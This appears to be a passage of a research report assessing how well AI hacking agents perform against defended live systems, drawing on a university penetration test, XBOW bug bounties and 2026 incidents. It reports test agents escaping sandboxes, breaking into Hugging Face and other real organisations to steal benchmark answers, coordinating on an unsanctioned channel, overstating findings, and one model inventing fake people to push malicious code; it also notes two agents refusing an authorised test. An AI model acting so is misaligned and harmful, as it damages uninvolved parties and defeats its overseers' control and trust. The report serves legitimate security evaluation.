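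The team also built an agent system, ARTEMIS. A supervisor model assigns work to sub-agents, which can investigate several machines at once, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents and a mix of five models as supervisor. Both ran for 16 hours, but the team scored only the first ten hours to make the comparison with the professionals fair.

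| Participant | Submissions | Valid | Severity score | Complexity score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
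| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS outperformed nine of the ten professionals, and the GPT-5 version outperformed five. Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck while exploring the network.

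Each valid vulnerability earned a severity weight *W*, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. It also earned points for how hard it was to find (*D*) and exploit (*E*), each rated from 1 to 10:

exploited: *W* + *D* + *E*

confirmed but not exploited: *W* + *D* − 0.2*E*

Lin and colleagues chose this formula to reward difficult work, whereas ordinary penetration tests favour flaws that are easy to exploit. The choice doesn't explain the mixed version's high rank, since that version came second on severity and third on complexity. But with one fewer critical finding, it would have dropped to third or fourth place overall. Each version ran only once, and the team acknowledged that its samples were too small for meaningful statistical tests.

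The formula deducts nothing for false reports, which favours the agents. Six of the 22 reports from the two versions of ARTEMIS were wrong, compared with one of the 71 from the professionals. Each group also submitted one duplicate. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page. An attacker who made the same mistake would waste time and leave failed logins in the records.

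ARTEMIS also missed some flaws that most of the professionals found. Eight of the ten found a way to control a Windows machine through a graphical web page, which ARTEMIS struggled to use. None of the professionals got into one old server, because modern browsers would not load its page, but both versions of ARTEMIS did.

The team then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed. The agent tried each one with five levels of hint. It found the right flaw in 8 of the 20 runs, and found each vulnerability at least once. Lin and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was recognising the flaws rather than exploiting them. GPT-5.5 also did better on Liu and colleagues' ranges when it received a description of the network, which suggests much the same.

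### What the agents cost

The version of ARTEMIS that came second overall cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a professional, who costs about $60. The best-known figure, $18 an hour, is for the version that used GPT-5 and beat only half of the professionals.

At those rates, ten hours of work cost about $30 per valid finding for the GPT-5 version and $66 for the mixed version. The professionals averaged 6.9 valid findings each, which would cost about $87 per finding at $60 an hour. The best of them found 13, which would cost $46 per finding.

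The agents' costs also leave out supervision. A member of the research team watched every run and could stop it, and someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. A company testing its own systems would probably pay for this supervision, though a criminal might not.

### The staff let flagged actions through

The university defended its systems. Its rules required monthly vulnerability scans, deadlines for fixing what the scans found, strict patching and a firewall on each host. Systems it rated moderate or high risk also had to have intrusion detection, endpoint detection and response, central logging and malware protection.

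Not every machine met these requirements, however. Six of the ten professionals got into a server's management controller with its factory password. The university did not add or remove machines for the study, so this is the kind of neglect that a tidy laboratory range can easily leave out.

The staff's response was much less realistic, because the IT team knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that it would otherwise have stopped. Those actions went ahead much as they would have if staff had been told not to intervene, although Lin and colleagues don't describe such an instruction. They list the lack of authentic defensive conditions as a limitation of the study.

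ARTEMIS's results therefore show what an agent could find and exploit on a production network with ordinary preventive controls but no effective response to alerts. The test resembles AISI's Zero Energy range in this respect, though the university's network was far larger and less tidy. The results provide almost no evidence about whether ARTEMIS could have kept its access if staff had treated it as an intruder.

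The professionals benefited from the same approvals, so the comparison between humans and AI is fairer than the absolute results. The approvals would still favour whoever set off more alerts, though. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and nobody knows whether it would still have come second if every flagged action had failed. Lin and colleagues do not report how many of each participant's actions were flagged. Those counts would have allowed a rough estimate of how much the approvals mattered, even without a second test.

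The rules also barred the agents from deceiving employees, locking accounts or disrupting services. A real attacker might do all three, so the results are not a strict upper bound on what a criminal could do.

### XBOW in public bug bounties

In a bug bounty programme, an organisation invites outsiders to attack its systems and rewards them for reporting flaws. The organisation usually doesn't know when a tester will arrive, so its normal defences are probably running. In this respect, bug bounties are more realistic than the university test.

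The security company XBOW entered its AI penetration tester in programmes on HackerOne, a platform that hosts them for many organisations. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the system reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard after submitting nearly 1,060 reports. The outcomes that XBOW lists add up to 1,044:

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved by the owner | 130 | 12% |
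| Acknowledged, mostly with no fix so far | 303 | 29% |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | 15% |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 | 20% |
| Informative only | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

Owners had accepted 433 reports, or 41% of the total. Leaving out reports that still awaited a decision raises the rate to 49%. Also counting duplicates as accepted, since they usually describe a real flaw that someone else reported first, raises it to 72%. Any of these might be a reasonable acceptance rate, depending on the question, but none supports XBOW's statement that owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue.

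Some of the "informative" reports may also describe real flaws. XBOW explains that many came from programmes whose rules excluded that type of flaw or flaws in third-party products. Those rules don't constrain attackers, so the acceptance rate may understate the share of reports that would have been useful to a criminal.

XBOW's security team reviewed the agent's findings before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. XBOW doesn't state how many findings the reviewers rejected, so the agent's own rate of false reports could be higher than the published outcomes suggest.

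Before that review, automated checks tested each finding. For cross-site scripting, a browser visited the site to confirm that the planted code ran. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW warns against trusting a language model's own statement that it has found a vulnerability. The six false reports from ARTEMIS, for example, had all passed a check by the agent itself.

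The software company Elastic says in *Agents vs. agents* that its bug bounty programme received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Elastic attributes the increase to AI-written reports, which are easy to produce, so the number of reports alone is poor evidence of hacking ability.

XBOW says very little about the defences its agent faced. It scored possible targets on many features, including whether they had a web application firewall (WAF), and used the scores to choose where to look. It doesn't say whether a WAF raised or lowered a target's score, or how often the agent succeeded against sites with and without one. If XBOW avoided protected sites, its results would come mostly from weaker targets. A criminal could choose targets the same way, but a company with a good WAF would then learn little from the results.

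XBOW reports no measurements of request limits either. One programme removed it for breaking a ban on automatic scanners, but that ban was a rule for participants, not a technical defence.

The live tests uncovered a previously unknown vulnerability in GlobalProtect, a remote-access product from the security company Palo Alto Networks that organisations rely on for protection. The flaw affected over 2,000 hosts. This shows that an agent can find new flaws in software running on production systems.

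Access to the running application seems to help a model a great deal. XBOW's *Mythos for Offensive Security* (2026) describes tests of Mythos Preview on open-source applications frozen at a version with a known flaw. The model's performance fell more when it lost access to the running site than when it lost the source code, even though the flaws were visible in the code. XBOW sells a system that provides such access, so it has a commercial interest in this result. If the result is right, a score for reading source code may understate what the same model can do when it can try its ideas on a working site.

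XBOW's bug bounty results don't show that its agent could break in unnoticed. The agent had permission and was meant to report each flaw to the owner, so it didn't need to avoid detection, and its activity might have alerted staff before they received the report. Evidence on agents that must avoid detection comes mainly from unauthorised attacks.

### The same agent in the laboratory and on a live network

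To measure transfer directly, researchers need to test the same agent in both settings. Lin and colleagues come close. Besides the live results, their paper gives scores on Cybench, the set of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, for three of the same combinations of agent program and model:

| Agent | Cybench | Live network score |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
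| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

ARTEMIS and CyAgent, both running GPT-5, performed almost equally well on Cybench. Their scores are consistent with 18 and 17 solved puzzles out of 37, and Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high as CyAgent, a large difference that was not apparent from their Cybench scores.

The likely reason is that a short puzzle doesn't require an agent to sustain a long investigation. CyAgent ended its own run after just under two hours, while ARTEMIS continued for the full 16. Lin and colleagues think ARTEMIS helps the model plan and carry out work on a large network but adds no security knowledge. A laboratory range with many machines might therefore have predicted the live results better than Cybench did.

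The two CyAgent versions also ranked differently on the two tests, with GPT-5 ahead on Cybench and Claude Sonnet 4 ahead on the live network. This is weak evidence that rankings fail to transfer, because the live gap of 4.2 points is smaller than the value of many single findings and each agent had only one run. The larger difference between ARTEMIS and CyAgent is harder to dismiss, but it also rests on one run of each.

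The comparison can't show how much a success rate falls on a live system, because the live score isn't a success rate. Cybench has a fixed number of puzzles, all with known solutions, but nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the university had. The ten professionals together found 49 different ones. The mixed ARTEMIS version's nine valid findings were therefore at most 18% of the vulnerabilities the study uncovered, and the best professional's 13 were at most 27%. Their shares of all the university's vulnerabilities are lower if any went undiscovered.

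XBOW also tested its system in both settings, first on CTF puzzles and its own benchmark, then on open-source software and finally on live sites. But its HackerOne record counts only reports, not the sites where the agent found nothing, so it doesn't give a live success rate to compare with the benchmark rate.

Lin and colleagues plan to build working replicas of live environments for repeated tests. Comparing the same agents' results on a replica and on the original network, with the same goals and time limits, would give a much better measure of how well replica results carry over to live systems. To measure the effect of active defenders, the researchers would also need a live run in which staff could evict the agent. CISA's authorised attacks on two infrastructure organisations show that such a test is possible, at least with human attackers.

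## What real intrusions and incidents show

Real intrusions are the most realistic evidence on whether AI agents can beat defended production systems, because the attacker has no permission and the defenders have no warning. But those who report them usually know only part of what happened. An AI company can see what its model did but little of the target's defences, and a victim may not know that the attacker was an AI. Several of the best-documented cases are accidents in which a model attacked real organisations during a hacking test.

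### An espionage campaign against about 30 organisations

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists the link to China as likely.

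Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from exploration to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and get a foothold, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as fully automated, which overstates what Anthropic reported.

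Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets. If a handful means three to six, the success rate was 10–20%. This is one of the few real AI campaigns with a known number of targets, but the rate is still very uncertain. Five successes in 30 would be compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 35%, and there may have been successes that Anthropic could not confirm.

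It is also unclear why the other attacks failed, because Anthropic did not describe the targets' defences. Firewalls may have blocked Claude, staff may have removed it, or it may have found no weakness. Anthropic may also have stopped some attacks itself, since it banned the group's accounts as it found them over ten days. Account bans would not have protected those targets if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers.

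Claude also overstated its results. It sometimes reported login details that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a program rejects a false flag immediately, but these attackers had to check Claude's findings themselves. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A laboratory success rate does not include the time an attacker loses to checking false findings.

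At the peak of the attack, Claude performed several operations per second, which an intrusion detection system could have detected. Anthropic notified the affected organisations but did not report whether any of them had already detected the attack.

### Six hundred firewalls with weak passwords

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon saw much more of the attacker's work because the attacker had left attack plans, victims' details and source code on a publicly accessible server.

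The attacker had limited skills and used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools. The attacker seems to have used them mainly for advice and programming, so the case is weaker evidence about AI agents that carry out attacks themselves.

Amazon saw no exploitation of flaws in the FortiGate software. The owners had left the firewalls' management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login factor. A firewall that blocks attacks in a laboratory can therefore let attackers into a production network if its owner configured it badly.

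AWS states that the attacker moved on to softer targets when it met stronger defences. The attacker's notes partly support this, as they record repeated failures against services that had the latest fixes or were closed to outside connections. At one organisation where the attacker already had access, it concluded that the most important systems were well protected.

These examples mostly concern preventive controls. Amazon gave no example of a security team detecting and evicting this attacker, so the case provides little evidence about active defenders. The attacker struggled to adapt when a plan failed, whereas the Astra models built and repaired their own tools on Zero Energy. So protections that discouraged this attacker might not stop a stronger agent.

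Amazon did not publish a count of failed attempts, so the attacker's success rate is unknown. 600 successes would be a rate of 10% if the attacker tried 6,000 firewalls, but 0.1% if it tried 600,000. The number of victim organisations is also uncertain, because some had several of the firewalls.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, is stronger evidence about agents because no human directed it. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release on the ExploitGym benchmark, with the safeguards that normally restrict hacking turned off. The agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to steal solutions to the benchmark.

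According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, roughly 160 an hour. The agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

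Hugging Face did have active defenders. Its monitoring system, which used a language model to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff then removed the attacker, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials, but the agents had already obtained private data.

The agents spread through the network over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that a slow response gave the agents more time, although the disclosure does not include the time of the first alert.

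Preventive controls stopped some of the agents' actions. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a production server, but the server's limited permissions prevented it from reading more sensitive information. The research model was responsible for most of the intrusion and got much further than Sol. Sol had failed every run on Zero Energy, a hardened range, so a model that cannot complete such a range may still be able to do part of a real attack. Sol had help in this case, because the agents shared methods and stolen credentials.

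### OpenAI's alerts and its claim about hardened systems

Incidents on OpenAI's own network also provide evidence on detection. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test. The staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after another alert, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut the service down and added protections, but OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days later.

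OpenAI connected its models to the intrusion only on 20 July, after another internal alert and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. As in the experiments with AI defenders, early detection did not prevent the attack. But staff may have taken these alerts less seriously because they knew the activity came from a test, so companies may respond differently to an outside attacker.

OpenAI (2026) concluded in its first statement that the hacking abilities measured in tests "do apply in real-world settings". The incident supports this, because the agents found unknown flaws and used them against a company's live, monitored systems. OpenAI's later claim that agents can attack "hardened production environments" is harder to assess, because Hugging Face did not describe the affected systems as hardened, and the agents also used customers' login credentials that were already exposed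 on the internet.

The incident does not give a success rate either, because OpenAI mentions unsuccessful attacks without counting them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside review, confirmed that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents used their unsanctioned communication channel. One successful intrusion by a large group that shares its discoveries is little evidence of how often a single agent would succeed.

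According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the review also covered only events from 7 to 13 July, at OpenAI's request. This left out the June alert and OpenAI's response after the intrusion.

The agents' attempts to cheat can also distort laboratory scores. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their channel were among those 198. If testers do not notice that an agent stole an answer from another organisation, they may count the theft as a solution to the original task.

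### Other tests that reached real organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

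Claude got in by basic means, such as weak passwords and services that required no login. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. These cases show that agents can break into weakly protected production systems undetected, without finding a complex flaw.

Most of the 141,006 runs never attacked a real organisation, so six in 141,006 is not a success rate. In one of the six, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, a rough success rate of 0.01%. But scanning a target is not the same as trying to break in, and the model stopped once it concluded that the company was real. Its success rate among the targets it seriously attacked could have been much higher.

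In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One was a security company's malware scanner, which gave Claude a way into the company's other systems.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Since Anthropic's first search missed an incident even with detailed records of its models' actions, outsiders with only network logs have probably missed more.

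### AISI's incident and tighter internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in July, in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

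In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that several attempts only narrowly failed.

The defence succeeded because a person reviewed the proposed change and refused it. The test environments in earlier sections do not include this kind of review. One refusal does not show how reliable such reviews are, and a busier or less experienced maintainer might have accepted the code.

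The percentages measure how often agents left the test's intended scope, not how often they could have beaten a defence. The runs were not independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within its scope.

The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security monitoring flagged it on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that detection after an incident will not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

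AISI has since decided to make testers justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test. AISI published an update on these changes on 1 October. Anthropic paused its hacking tests when it discovered its incidents, and OpenAI initially cut off all outgoing network access from the affected research environment.

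These restrictions protect people who never agreed to be tested. They also make it less likely that tests will accidentally produce evidence about live systems. Researchers who want such evidence will have to arrange tests with the systems' owners, and then, as before, the defenders may know about the test.

### Honeypots that look for AI agents

Honeypots on the public internet can record attacks that no AI company or victim has reported. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) describes one run by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI. The honeypot imitated a vulnerable server that accepts remote logins. Over about three months, it recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents.

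To identify agents, the honeypot hid instructions for language models in its output and timed each visitor's responses. Following the instructions suggests that a model is reading the output, and a quick response makes a human less likely.

Some or all of the eight could be false alarms, because a test that wrongly flagged one ordinary attempt in a million would produce about that many. A person using a chatbot could also be hard to distinguish from an autonomous agent.

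The count could also be too low, because an agent may ignore the hidden instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind attacks, notes that some agents can recognise honeypots and avoid them. Identifying the model behind an attack is harder still. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from its intruder but did not know which model was responsible until OpenAI came forward.

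*Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the same honeypot, puts the AI share of attacks at roughly 0.0001% and calls the results preliminary. That figure divides eight potential agents by millions of attempts. One ordinary attacker can make thousands of attempts, so the AI share of attackers could be much higher.

An undated copy of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard shows a later total of about 16.6 million interactions. The eight potential agents date from 2024, before any of the incidents described above, so they are a poor guide to how common AI attackers are now. An exposed server also mostly attracts attackers who try many addresses, and would probably have missed a group that chose its targets as carefully as the one using Claude Code.

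More importantly, honeypots are meant to attract attacks, so even a perfect count of AI agents' attacks on them would not show how often agents get past a company's defences.

### Why known cases do not give a success rate

Whether an attack becomes public depends partly on luck. Amazon learned about the FortiGate attacker because the attacker had left files exposed, and Anthropic detected the espionage group because the group used Anthropic's model. The break-ins that the victims missed might never have become known if Anthropic had not searched its test records.

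Suppose a share *s* of attacks succeeds, a share *a* of the successes becomes public, and a share *b* of the failures does. The success rate among publicly known attacks is then

*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

The success rate among publicly reported attacks equals the true rate only if successes and failures are equally likely to become public. The table uses hypothetical figures to show how two very different success rates could produce the same public record from 10,000 attacks.

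| | Few attacks succeed | Half of attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 2% | 50% |
| Successful attacks | 200 | 5,000 |
| Share of successes made public | 30% | 1.2% |
| Publicly known successes | 60 | 60 |
| Failed attacks | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| Share of failures made public | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Publicly known failures | About 10 | 10 |

In both cases, about 86% of the publicly known attacks succeeded, so someone with only the public record could not tell whether the true success rate was 2% or 50%.

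Companies have little reason to announce that a firewall blocked an attack, so failures are under-reported, and known cases could overstate how often agents succeed. Known cases could also understate how capable and stealthy the best agents are, because the most successful spies may go unnoticed for months, while noisy or careless attackers are easier to catch.

AI companies can count attempts better than most victims can, because they have records of what their models did. Anthropic has continued to publish reports on misuse, and Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and related research, lists 37 tracked groups under the September 2026 report. The number of groups doesn't show how many attacks there were. A company's records also cover only attackers who use its own models, so they would not include an attacker running an open-weight model on private computers.

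To calculate a success rate, researchers would need counts of both failed and successful attacks, and details of each target's defences. AISI's incident report comes closer than most to a full count because AISI reviewed all 122 runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. But the agents in those runs were not all trying to break into the same kind of target, so even complete records do not give a success rate against defended production systems.
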